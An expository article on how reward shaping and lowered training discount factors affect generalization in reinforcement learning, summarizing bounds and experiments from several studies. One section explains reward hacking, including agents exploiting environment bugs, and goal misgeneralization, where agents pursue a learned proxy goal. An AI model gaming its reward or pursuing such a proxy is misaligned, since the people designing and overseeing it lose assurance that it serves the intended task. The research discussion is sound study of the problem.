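# Reward shaping and the training discount factor in reinforcement learning: effects on generalization and on what agents learn to pursue

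## Training objectives, task objectives and limited data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the designer chooses it to express what the agent should achieve. Designers often train an agent on a different objective from the one they will use to judge it. They may add rewards for intermediate steps (reward shaping) or lower the discount factor, which sets how much distant rewards count. Either technique can produce an agent that does better on the original objective than one trained on it directly. But the changed objective may have a different best behaviour, and the agent may keep pursuing what it learned from that objective in situations the designer never tested.

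### States, rewards and discounting

Researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines an MDP by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing by considering its history.

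A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return adds them up with a discount for delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Because the transitions are random, and sometimes the policy is too, the same policy can produce different returns from the same starting state. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there on. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.

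Changing the discount factor γ can change the optimal policy even when the rewards stay the same. For example, an agent might have to choose between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 10 in 20 steps, with no other rewards available. At γ = 0.9, the delayed reward adds 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, to the return, so the optimal policy takes the 2. At γ = 0.99, it adds about 8.2, so the optimal policy waits. The switch comes at about γ = 0.92. A common rule of thumb converts the discount factor into a planning horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, which gives 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. Rewards beyond this horizon still count, but less. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away keeps 12% of its weight.

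### Two changes to the training objective

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is part of the task, so changing it changes what counts as success. The other, which they call the guidance discount factor, is only a parameter of the algorithm that computes the policy; "training discount factor" is a more general name for it. *On overfitting and asymptotic bias in batch reinforcement learning with partial observability* (2017) uses Γ for the training factor and γ for the evaluation factor, with Γ < γ.

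Reward shaping changes the other half of the objective. The designer adds a function F(s, a, s′) to the task reward R(s, a, s′), usually to pay for intermediate progress when the task reward is rare or comes late. In a maze that pays only at the exit, F might pay a little for each step that brings the agent closer. With both changes in place, training and evaluation look like this:

- Training maximizes the expected sum of Γᵏ × (R + F) over steps k = 0, 1, 2, …
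- Evaluation measures the expected sum of γᵏ × R over the same steps.

The two objectives agree when F is zero and Γ equals γ. Otherwise, the best policy for one may be poor for the other. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged if F is a difference of "potentials" between states. Lowering the discount factor has no such general guarantee. For example, an agent trained with a discount factor of 0.9 will take a reward of 2 now over a reward of 10 in 20 steps, even though the designer, who discounts at 0.99, values the later reward at 8.2. More experience will not correct this, because taking the 2 is optimal under the agent's training objective.

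The usual reason for accepting such a loss was that algorithms converge faster with a low discount factor. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, showed that a lower discount factor can also improve the solution, at least when the algorithm works with approximate values. Later work linked this improvement to limited data. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the low discount factor as a form of regularization, which keeps a learning algorithm from fitting its data too closely. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found support for shorter horizons, especially where the agent sees only part of the state.

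### Two meanings of generalization

These results are often summed up as "better generalization", but François-Lavet and colleagues give generalization two meanings. The first is good performance in the same environment the agent trained in, despite having only limited data from it. The second is good performance in a related environment, which shares patterns with the training environment but may differ in its dynamics, its rewards or what the agent observes.

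A method that helps with scarce data may not help when the environment changes, so it matters which of the two each experiment below tested. The experiments on randomly generated environments and on pre-recorded data concern limited data from one environment, as does most of the work that combines shaping with a short horizon to speed up learning. The experiments on learned goals concern related environments, because the designer trains an agent in one set of levels and then changes the levels. The circling bicycle, the expert-written rewards and the cases of reward hacking raise a more basic problem, since the training objective can favour the wrong behaviour even in the training environment.

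### Asymptotic bias and overfitting

For the limited-data meaning, François-Lavet and colleagues split the lost performance into two parts. Let V(best) be the value of the optimal policy, V(D) the value of the policy that the algorithm learns from a data set D, and V(∞) the value of the policy it would learn from unlimited data. All three use the evaluation measure. Then, averaging over the data sets that chance might have produced,

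V(best) − E[V(D)] = [V(best) − V(∞)] + E[V(∞) − V(D)].

The first bracket on the right is the asymptotic bias, the loss that remains however much data the agent gets. The other term is the error due to finite data, or overfitting, which occurs when the policy fits accidents of the sample. The equation is true by construction, since it only adds and subtracts V(∞), but it is useful because changing the training objective affects the two terms separately. A change that adds 1 unit of bias and removes 3 units of overfitting reduces the total loss by 2 units, even though the algorithm is then trained on an objective that differs from the task objective.

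An 11-state toy environment from the same book shows how this trade-off can arise. The agent starts in the centre of a three-by-three grid and moves one cell at a time. Leaving the grid on the left always succeeds and leads to a state with a reward of 0.6. Trying to leave on the right succeeds one time in four and leads to a state with a reward of 1. After either reward, the agent returns to the centre. Going left is better because it yields 0.6 every three steps, or 0.2 per step, while going right yields 1 every six steps on average, or about 0.17 per step.

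Suppose the data set holds one trial of each action in each cell. Three cells border the right edge, and the chance that at least one of the three attempts to exit there succeeded is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. If any did, an algorithm that treats the recorded frequencies as the true probabilities will consider that exit certain and send the agent right.

A lower training discount factor corrects the agent's choice in some of these cases. If the lucky attempt was in a corner cell, the agent needs one more step to reach the 1 than to reach the 0.6, and heavy discounting reduces the value of the 1 relative to the 0.6. François-Lavet and colleagues show this with a discount factor close to 0, but the returns imply that any value below about 0.69 keeps the agent on the left. If the lucky attempt was in the middle cell, both rewards are equally far away, so no discount factor helps. The middle cell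 is misleading in 25% of data sets, and only a corner cell is misleading in about 33%. Lowering the discount factor reduces the expected loss in average reward per step from about 0.027 to about 0.008.

In this grid the remedy adds no bias, because an agent with full knowledge would go left at any discount factor above zero. In the choice between 2 now and 10 later, it adds a large bias, and if the agent already knows the rewards, there is no overfitting to remove. Real tasks fall somewhere between these two cases. At the best setting, a further reduction in overfitting would be offset by an equal increase in bias, but François-Lavet and colleagues concede that there is usually no formula for finding that setting. A designer can instead hold back part of the data and use it to estimate how well each candidate policy would do. Overfitting shrinks as the data set grows, which weakens the case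 for a distorted objective.

Jiang and colleagues give a more general explanation of why discounting restrains overfitting. When Γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so, barring ties, the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. As Γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on those probabilities. A lower Γ therefore leaves fewer policies to choose from, which limits how far noise in the data can lead to a bad choice.

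### Limited agents and substitute rewards

Agents can be limited by their planning or perception as well as by scarce data. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) distinguish the objective reward, which expresses the designer's goal, from the internal reward, which the agent maximizes. They claim that an agent with limited planning or perception can score higher on the objective reward when its internal reward is different.

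Their test environment is a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the corridor ends, and each time it eats one, another appears at one of the other two ends. The objective reward is 1 per worm. The internal reward adds a bonus for actions the bird has not recently taken in its current location. In one experiment the researchers limited how many steps ahead the bird could plan. With eight or more steps it could always find the worm, and the worm reward alone was optimal. With zero steps it moved at random under any reward. Between those extremes the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

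Another experiment did not limit how far ahead the bird could plan, but the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. The table gives worms eaten per step, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 |
| Worm reward only | 0.0000086 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

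The agent rewarded only for eating worms, which was the designer's goal, performed by far the worst, well below random movement. The best internal reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, and the agent trained on it ate far more worms than the first.

The substitute reward achieved this gain by reducing asymptotic bias, not overfitting. The runs were long, and the limited bird would have kept failing with any amount of experience because it could not represent where the worm might be. So the usual account, in which a distorted objective adds bias and removes overfitting, holds for an algorithm that could find the optimal policy with enough data. For a weaker algorithm, the distortion may reduce both. However, Sorg and colleagues found their weights by running many candidate rewards in the environment and keeping the best, which a designer with little data cannot do. They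 also conjecture that the advantage disappears for an agent without limits, which would do best with the designer's original reward.

### Three things called "the objective"

Reinforcement learning involves a task objective and a training objective, and a trained agent may also have a learned objective. The task objective is what the designer wants achieved, expressed as the task reward. The training objective is the reward the algorithm maximizes, including any shaping, discounted by the training discount factor. The learned objective is the goal that best describes what the trained agent pursues, including in situations outside its training.

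For Sorg's bird, the last two coincide by construction, since it plans with its internal reward function at every step. Many modern agents are instead neural networks that map observations directly to actions, and the reward is used only to adjust the network during training. The trained network's dispositions may fit several different goals equally well as long as the agent stays in familiar surroundings.

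In reward hacking, an agent earns high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in a new situation even though its training reward was correct.

Reward hacking involves a difference between the task reward and the reward used in training. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as doing well by a proxy reward and badly by the true one, and cites a formal definition in which a proxy is "hackable" if it ranks some policy above a better one. By analogy, lowering the discount factor can cause the same misranking without changing the rewards, since at 0.9 the policy that takes the reward of 2 ranks above the one that waits for the reward of 10. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds cases in which the reward is reasonable but a bug in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge, though it describes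 the boundary between a bad reward and a bad environment as fuzzy.

In goal misgeneralization, the gap is between the training reward and the objective the agent learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that optimizing a reward in training does not guarantee that the agent learns to pursue it. The agent may instead learn a proxy that coincided with the reward in training, such as running to the end of the level, where the coin always was. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. They also note that limited agents often earn more true reward when trained on a proxy, which was Sorg's point. Designers add shaping rewards to provide frequent feedback, so the property that makes these rewards useful may also make agents likely to adopt them as goals. Whether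 agents do so is an empirical question, which Brown and Young (2026), for example, approach in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* by placing trained agents in new environments and recording what they pursue.

The two diagnoses are easy to confuse once the training objective has been changed on purpose. Langosco and colleagues treat the training reward and the intended goal as the same, which is reasonable when nobody has altered the reward. But suppose an agent trained with a bonus for approaching the exit keeps circling near exits in a new maze. It may have learned to pursue the shaped reward, in which case the bonus is at fault, or it may have learned a habit that no part of the reward favoured. To tell which, a researcher has to work out which policy is optimal under the shaped reward before looking at what the agent does.

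## Shorter planning horizons in randomly generated environments

In the 11-state grid, a lucky attempt in a corner no longer misleads the agent when the training discount factor, Γ, is below a threshold. Comparing two streams of reward gives this threshold. Going left earns 0.6 on every third action, so the value of that stream from the start is 0.6Γ²/(1 − Γ³).

After the lucky attempt, the corner exit seems to pay 1 on every fourth action, which would be worth Γ³/(1 − Γ⁴). An algorithm that trusts the data sends the agent left only if

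0.6Γ²/(1 − Γ³) > Γ³/(1 − Γ⁴),

which gives the threshold of about 0.69. At Γ = 0.5 the left is worth 0.17 and the corner 0.13, while at Γ = 0.9 the left is worth 1.79 and the corner 2.12.

Below the threshold, only a lucky attempt from the middle cell still sends the agent the wrong way, so the failure rate falls from about 58% to 25%.

This protection depends on the grid's layout. If the 0.6 reward were as far away as the corner exits seem to be, lowering the discount factor would not help in any of these cases. François-Lavet and colleagues offer the grid only as an illustration. To find out whether short horizons help more generally, researchers have used randomly generated environments.

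### Planning with an estimated model

Jiang and colleagues study an agent that estimates a model of its environment and then plans with it. For each action in each state, the agent calculates the fraction of tries that led to each next state, and uses these fractions as the transition probabilities. It then computes the policy that is optimal in the estimated model under Γ. This method is called certainty-equivalence control because the agent acts as if its estimates were certain.

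The designer judges the resulting policy in the true environment, under the evaluation discount factor γ. Jiang and colleagues define the planning loss as the largest shortfall over all starting states s:

planning loss = max over s of [V(optimal policy, s) − V(computed policy, s)].

Both values use the true transition probabilities and γ. If the estimated model is exact, setting Γ equal to γ makes the loss zero, so the only reason to lower Γ is to save computation. With an inexact model, a lower Γ may also reduce the loss.

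One intuitive reason, given in *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022), is that a shorter horizon accumulates less error along a plan, and so may give better results even under the longer evaluation horizon. Jiang and colleagues' explanation, that a lower Γ leaves fewer policies to choose from, is based on a theorem.

### How the discount factor limits the choice of policy

Fix the states, the actions and the rewards, and let the transition probabilities take any values. Some policies will be optimal for at least one choice of probabilities, and others for none. Jiang and colleagues prove three facts about the set of policies that can be optimal:

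- At Γ = 0 it contains exactly one policy, if no state has two actions tied for the highest reward.
- As Γ rises, the set may gain policies but never loses any.
- At some Γ below 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, unless the agent can get the highest reward in every state.

Jiang and colleagues describe the guaranteed number as "almost all" of the |A|^|S| deterministic policies, but this overstates the share for small problems. With 10 states and 2 actions, the guarantee covers 256 of 1,024 policies.

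The proof that the set never loses a policy relies on slowing the environment down. If a policy is optimal in some environment at a discount factor of 0.5, it is also optimal at 0.9 in a copy where each action leaves the agent in place with probability 8/9 and otherwise works as before. Each real move in the copy takes nine steps on average, and discounting by 0.9 per step over that random wait gives an expected discount of exactly 0.5 per move. The agent keeps collecting the reward for its current state and action while it waits, which multiplies the value of every policy by 5 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For any Γ and a higher Γ′, the probability of staying in place is (1 − Γ/Γ′)/(1 − Γ), and values grow by a factor of (1 − Γ)/(1 − Γ′).

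To establish the guaranteed number, the proof constructs an environment to suit a given policy. The agent moves to the state with the highest reward and stays there if it follows the policy, but ends up permanently in a state with lower reward if it deviates. With Γ close enough to 1, this permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward, so the policy is optimal whatever actions it prescribes in the other |S| − 2 states.

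These proofs allow any transition probabilities, however contrived, and they don't show whether the set grows gradually with Γ or jumps at some value, which would make Γ of little use for fine adjustment. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the growth by simulation. They fixed the rewards for 10 states and 2 actions and drew random transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The number of policies they found rose gradually, roughly as 11e^Γ − 10, which is 1 at Γ = 0 and about 20 at Γ = 0.99. Γ therefore controls the number of policies gradually, but the rewards alone rule out nearly all of the 1,024 policies in typical random environments.

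### A bound on the planning loss

Jiang and colleagues use the size of this set, N(Γ), to bound the planning loss. Suppose the agent knows the rewards exactly, has n samples of each action in each state, and never receives a reward below 0 or above Rmax. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ Rmax × (γ − Γ)/((1 − γ)(1 − Γ)) + 2Rmax/(1 − Γ)² × √(ln(2|S||A|N(Γ)/δ)/(2n)).

The first term, the horizon term, accounts for the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor. It falls to zero as Γ approaches γ. The second, the sampling term, accounts for errors in the estimated model. It grows with Γ and halves when the agent has four times as much data. The sum is typically lowest at an intermediate Γ, which rises with n.

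The bound is a very weak numerical guarantee. Its horizon term equals the maximum reward, Rmax, times the difference between the two planning horizons, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − Γ). For γ = 0.99 and Γ = 0.9, that is (100 − 10) Rmax = 90 Rmax, when no policy can earn more than 100 Rmax in total. The term is so large because it compares a policy's value under γ with its value under Γ. If every action in an environment gave a reward of 1, every policy would be worth 100 under γ and 10 under Γ. The horizon term would be 90, even though choosing a policy with the shorter horizon would lose no reward.

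With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples of each action in each state and 95% confidence, the sampling term adds at least 82 at Γ = 0.9, even if N(Γ) is only 1. This brings the total above 170, although the loss cannot exceed 100. For this amount of data, the bound is lowest at Γ = 0, where the agent ignores future rewards, but it is still 99.8, only 0.2 below the maximum possible loss. Arumugam and colleagues calculated that it takes more than 900,000 samples for the bound to be lowest at the full evaluation discount factor. The formula explains why the best Γ should rise with the amount of data, but a designer could not use it to choose a value.

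The bound based on counting policies also requires known rewards. If the rewards could vary along with the transitions, any policy could be optimal at any Γ, so the count would be the same for every Γ. For estimated rewards, Jiang and colleagues prove another bound that replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely the values of the available policies can match random noise. This complexity rose with Γ in 10,000 simulated environments, but they did not prove that it always does.

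### Experiments with random environments

For their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action in each state could lead to 5 of the 10 states, with random probabilities, and its average reward was a random number between 0 and 1. The evaluation discount factor was 0.99. For each MDP, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories). Each trajectory consisted of 10 random actions from a random starting state. Five trajectories give an average of only 2.5 samples per state-action pair, and 50 give 25. The agent estimated rewards and transitions from each data set, then planned with 11 values of Γ from 0 to 0.99.

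In the environment that Jiang and colleagues plot as typical, the planning loss fell as Γ rose from zero, reached its lowest point well before 0.99, and then rose again. More data reduced the loss and moved its lowest point to a higher Γ. Across all the environments, the average best Γ was between 0.4 and 0.65 and increased with the number of trajectories. The best Γ was also positively correlated with the amount of data in almost every individual environment.

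An average Γ of 0.4 to 0.65 implies a planning horizon of only two or three steps, for a task with an evaluation horizon of 100. The low average may be partly due to how ties were handled. Nearby values of Γ often give the same policy and so the same loss, and Jiang and colleagues broke these ties at random, which can pull the average towards the middle of the range. Ties do not explain the U-shaped curve, however, because it plots the loss itself.

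A related test supports overfitting as the cause. Jiang and colleagues gave the agent 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples of each action in each state, and measured the value of its policy in both the estimated model and the true environment. As Γ increased up to 0.99, the value kept rising in the estimated model but rose and then fell in the true environment. Similarly, in supervised learning, a model that is too flexible for its data performs better on the training examples but worse on new ones.

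Two other groups reproduced the U-shaped curve. Arumugam and colleagues used the same kind of environment, then limited the planner in other ways. In one test they left the discount factor unchanged and made the planner assume that a fraction ε of its actions would be random. The results were nearly a mirror image of the curve for Γ. An intermediate ε was best, and the best ε fell as the data increased.

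Another test used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently in a target area. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the spacecraft's motion, then trained policy networks of different sizes inside that learned model. Performance in the learned model kept improving as the policy networks grew, but performance in the actual simulator declined beyond about 250 hidden units. These tests fit the explanation that a low Γ helps by narrowing the choice of policies, since narrowing that choice in other ways also helped.

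Khetarpal and colleagues reproduced the curve in a random environment with 10 states and 2 actions. They then gave the planner prior knowledge by mixing its estimated transition probabilities with the true average probabilities of a family of similar environments. With the number of samples fixed, putting more weight on this accurate prior lowered the loss and lengthened the best horizon. The best horizon therefore depends on how accurate the model is, and more data matters because it usually makes the model more accurate.

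### Short horizons without scarce data

A planner with a perfect simulator can also make errors, because it may not have time to run enough simulations. Jiang and colleagues tested this on RockSample, a standard planning problem in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks on a map. They used UCT, a tree-search algorithm that simulates many possible futures from the current state and picks the most promising action. Instead of a discount factor, they varied the length of each simulated future, up to 20 steps.

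Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, so even the deepest search covered only a small part of one. Yet the highest reward always came from an intermediate depth. The best depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. Searching deeper with the same number of simulated futures spread them over more possibilities and made the estimate of each less reliable.

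Petrik and Scherrer found a similar effect in Tetris six years before Jiang and colleagues. A line counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the natural evaluation discount factor is 1. They used approximate value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of how good each position is. Tetris has too many positions to store a value for each, so the algorithm estimated the values from a few standard features of the board. With a training discount factor between 0.84 and 0.88, its policies removed a little over 20,000 lines per game on average, compared with about 4,000 with a discount factor of 1. The best earlier results from methods of this type were around 6,000.

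Discount factors of 0.84 to 0.88 correspond to a planning horizon of only six to eight steps. Petrik and Scherrer attribute the success of so short a horizon to the timing of rewards. The board is 10 squares wide and each piece has 4 squares, so the player completes a line about once every 2.5 pieces, but errors enter the estimated values at every step. Lowering the discount factor therefore removes more error than it adds by neglecting later rewards. They show that the usual error bounds can be far too high when the discount factor is close to 1, so they are cautious about predicting the best value and recommend trying a range.

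Planners that use neural networks as models face the same difficulty today. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) notes that such planners often simulate only a few steps, because longer simulations need more computation and let prediction errors build up. The study measured how far ahead these models can guide a choice between actions. At many points in successful expert demonstrations, it used a five-step simulation to compare the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The models reliably ranked the expert's actions above the random ones only when the target was no more than 5 to 10 steps away. When the target was the end of the task, none of the five models tested did so. A planner that simulates only a few steps may therefore lack guidance towards a distant goal.

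### Choosing the training discount factor

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing Γ by cross-validation, which designers already use to tune other learning algorithms. The designer randomly divides the recorded transitions into k equal parts and sets one aside. For each candidate Γ, the agent estimates a model from the remaining parts and uses Γ to compute a policy. The designer then estimates another model from the part set aside and calculates what the policy would earn in it under the evaluation discount factor γ. After repeating this with each part in turn, the designer picks the Γ whose policies earn the most on average.

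Held-out data usually give an unbiased estimate of the loss in supervised learning, but they do not give an unbiased estimate of a policy's value here, because that value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities. In the 11-state grid, for example, a policy of leaving through the middle cell on the right has a true reward of 1/6 per step. With a single recorded attempt, the estimated chance of success is 100% in a quarter of data sets and 0% in the rest, which averages to the correct 25%. But the policy's estimated reward is 1/3 per step in that quarter and zero in the rest, which averages to 1/12, half the true value.

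Jiang and colleagues warn that cross-validation may make a short-sighted policy look better than it is, because a model estimated from little data may look less random than the real environment. This bias shrinks quickly as the data grow, but designers most need help choosing Γ when they have little data. Still, in the paper's test on 10,000 random environments, cross-validation with the data split into three parts came close to the best fixed Γ at every data size. A Γ of 0.99 gave a relatively large loss with few trajectories, and a small Γ did so with many.

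### Environments in which a short horizon costs little

The bound of Jiang and colleagues depends on the environment's structure only through the number of policies. It does not account for how much value differs between states, or how much the agent's actions affect which state comes next. Lefebvre and Durand derive a bound that includes both.

They measure the loss against the Blackwell discount factor, the value above which the optimal policy no longer changes. In the choice between a reward of 2 now and 10 in 20 steps, this value is the switching point of about 0.92. Every environment with finitely many states and actions has one, but it can be hard to find. Mathematicians are still improving the general estimates, as in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026).

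Lefebvre and Durand describe an environment by two quantities. The value variation κ is the largest difference in value between any two states under the policy that is optimal for Γ. The action variation d measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 (no influence) to 2 (completely different outcomes). Writing B for the Blackwell discount factor, they bound the bias from a short horizon, building on earlier work by Jiang, Singh and Tewari:

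bias ≤ (d/2) × κ × (B − Γ)/((1 − B)(1 − B(1 − d/2))).

They refine the bound by calculating d only over states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies choose different actions. If the two policies agree everywhere, the bound is zero.

With B = 0.99, Γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the worst case is κ = 10 and d = 2, which gives a bound of 90, equal to the horizon term of Jiang and colleagues. If the values of any two states differ by at most 1, the bound falls to 9 or less. If actions do not affect the next state, the bound is zero and the agent can safely consider only immediate rewards. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system in which today's recommendation does not affect the outcome of later ones.

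They add a similar bound on the loss from an inexact model, but it multiplies the model's error by (1 − Γ)/(1 − B), which is 10 in the example above. The combined bound is therefore tighter than the one from Jiang and colleagues only if the model is accurate enough. In Lefebvre and Durand's simulations, it was tighter in roughly 80% of environments or more, depending on Γ and the amount of data. They acknowledge that a designer still cannot calculate the bound without knowing the true environment.

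Their simulations used 10,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to 3 states. Even at Γ = 0, the bias averaged no more than about 4% of the optimal value. In such environments the agent soon ends up in a random state whatever it does, so planning ahead gains it little. By contrast, in the choice between a reward of 2 now and 10 later, a short-sighted agent loses about three quarters of the attainable value. Results from random environments therefore show that short horizons can reduce overfitting, but they understate how much value an agent could lose with a short horizon in a task where one early decision has large delayed effects.

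### Partial observability

Lefebvre and Durand then made states harder for the agent to tell apart by merging the 10 states of each environment into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The agent chose its action from the current observation alone. With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factor and the bias at any given Γ both tended to be lower. With a single observation, it was optimal to consider only the immediate reward.

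An agent that cannot distinguish some states loses less from a short planning horizon, partly because it has less to gain from planning. This loss is measured against the best policy available to an agent with the same limitation. Lefebvre and Durand prove that merging states cannot increase the agent's influence over what it will observe next. Merging usually narrows the differences in value as well, because each observation averages over several states, although these differences sometimes grew at high discount factors. An agent that remembers earlier observations might have more to gain from planning, like the version of Sorg's bird that kept track of where the worm could be.

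Lefebvre and Durand also tested a neural network on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step, up to 500. They trained 10 agents for each combination of five training discount factors, from 0 to 0.98, and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount factor gave the best results. With moderate noise, some lower discount factors did better, and with strong noise no agent learned the task.

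They attribute the result under moderate noise to a smaller bias. The experiment cannot confirm this, because noisy sensors also make learning less reliable, and a lower discount factor might have helped by reducing the resulting error instead. In the merged environments, they could calculate the bias directly because they knew every transition probability.

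## Lower discount factors on uneven and pre-recorded data

The experiments on random environments used either equal numbers of trials of each action or data from random behaviour, so no action was systematically rarer than the others. Records of real decisions are seldom so balanced. For example, a hospital may have thousands of records of a standard treatment and only a few of an alternative. In *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) note that designers in medicine, mobile health and education often lower the training discount factor, sometimes to zero, particularly when data are scarce. They prove that lowering it amounts to making a specific assumption about the environment, one that is poorly suited to uneven data.

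### Discounting as a chance of random jumps

A lower discount factor is usually understood as making an agent ignore the distant future, but a theorem of Rathnam and colleagues shows that it can also be understood as making the agent expect random jumps. Suppose an agent plans with the full evaluation discount factor γ but expects, with probability ε at every step, to jump to a state drawn from a distribution D that doesn't depend on its current state or action. This agent has the same optimal policy as one that plans with the discount factor (1 − ε)γ and expects no jumps. For γ = 0.99, a training discount factor Γ of 0.9 corresponds to ε = 1/11.

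To prove this, write T(s, a, s′) for the transition probabilities, Q(s, a) for the best expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s′) for the best expected return from the next state s′. With jumps, these values satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ [(1 − ε)T(s, a, s′) + εD(s′)] V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states. Separating the two parts of the sum gives

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − ε)γ Σ T(s, a, s′)V(s′) + c, with c = εγ Σ D(s′)V(s′).

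Because c is the same for every state s and action a, the equation describes a task without jumps, with the discount factor (1 − ε)γ and a bonus of c at every step. The bonus raises every policy's return by c/(1 − (1 − ε)γ), which is 10c if the lower discount factor is 0.9. Removing the bonus therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and gives the original task with a lower discount factor.

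The theorem covers tasks that never end. If an episode could end, a bonus at every step would favour policies that postpone the end.

For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 now or 10 in 20 steps. If it expects a jump at one step in 11, it has a 15% chance of completing the 20 steps undisturbed. Discounting by 0.99 per step lowers the weight of the later reward to 12%, exactly its weight with a discount factor of 0.9 and no jumps. The agent therefore takes the 2 in both cases.

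The distribution D has no effect on the policy. The jump could lead to any state with equal probability, or always to the same one. The policy is also the same if the jump ends the task and all further reward, which matches a classic interpretation of discounting as a constant risk that the task will stop.

### The implied prior

Statisticians often protect an estimate from accidents in a small sample by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. These imaginary observations are a prior. If an agent has n real observations of an action in a state and adds m imaginary ones distributed according to D, then D has a weight of m/(n + m) in its estimate. Planning with a lower discount factor gives D the weight ε for every state-action pair. Setting the two weights equal gives

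m = n × ε/(1 − ε) = n × (γ − Γ)/Γ.

For γ = 0.99 and Γ = 0.9, m is a tenth of n. A pair that the agent has observed 100 times gets 10 imaginary observations, and a pair it has observed twice gets 0.2. A designer would want the second pair to get more imaginary observations than the first, because the agent has too little data about it to trust.

Suppose an environment has ten states, and both recorded trials of a rare action led to the best one. If the 0.2 imaginary observations are spread evenly over the ten states, the agent still estimates a 92% chance that the action leads to the best state. With 10 imaginary observations, the estimate is 25%.

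Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularization of pairs with more data. Those pairs do get more imaginary observations, but the correction makes up the same share of every pair's estimate, one eleventh in this example. This is a weakness because the correction should have a larger share when a pair has less data. The common distribution D is another weakness, because it can be a poor guess for most actions if their effects are very different.

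### Tests on River Swim and other environments

River Swim is a row of six states in which the agent can swim left, which always succeeds and leads towards a small reward, or right against the current, which can fail but leads towards a larger one. In this and other environments, Rathnam and colleagues compared a lower discount factor with a uniform prior, which adds the same number of imaginary observations to every state-action pair and spreads them evenly over all possible next states. The agent knew the rewards and estimated the transition probabilities from simulated records. The researchers averaged the loss over 5,000 data sets for each main comparison.

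When every state-action pair had the same number of observations, the two methods had identical losses, as the theorem requires. For the main comparisons, the researchers drew the state and action of each observation at random, so the counts differed only by chance. Even this mild unevenness gave the uniform prior a clearly lower loss in River Swim and in the ten-state random environments of Jiang and colleagues. In a four-by-four grid, the two methods did about equally well.

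An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023), found the same advantage for the uniform prior in an environment of nine states that form two loops. A more realistic test used a simulator based on data from patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Each month the agent decided whether to give a chemotherapy drug, and its reward was the reduction in tumour size minus a penalty for treatment. The lower discount factor and the uniform prior performed similarly in this test. The flaw therefore made a visible difference in three of the five environments.

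The choice of D also mattered. In River Swim, the researchers tried a prior under which swimming left always moves the agent left and swimming right always moves it right. This did better than the other two methods, which assume that both actions have the same effect in every state.

The earlier version also reinterprets a method that Arumugam and colleagues tested, in which the planner assumes that some of its actions will be random. This assumption mixes the outcomes of each action with the average outcome of all actions in the same state. Rathnam and colleagues compared this method with the uniform prior in a ten-state environment, varying how random the transitions were and how much the two actions differed. The method whose mixing distribution was closer to the true transitions had lower loss.

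### A separate correction for each action

The remedy that Rathnam and colleagues propose is to choose ε separately for each state-action pair, so as to minimize the expected squared error of its estimated transition probabilities. For a uniform prior over |S| states and a pair with n observations, the best weight is

ε = K/(K + n), with K = Σ T(1 − T) / Σ (1/|S| − T)²,

where T stands for the true probability of each next state. The numerator of K measures how random the outcome is, and the denominator measures how far the true probabilities are from uniform.

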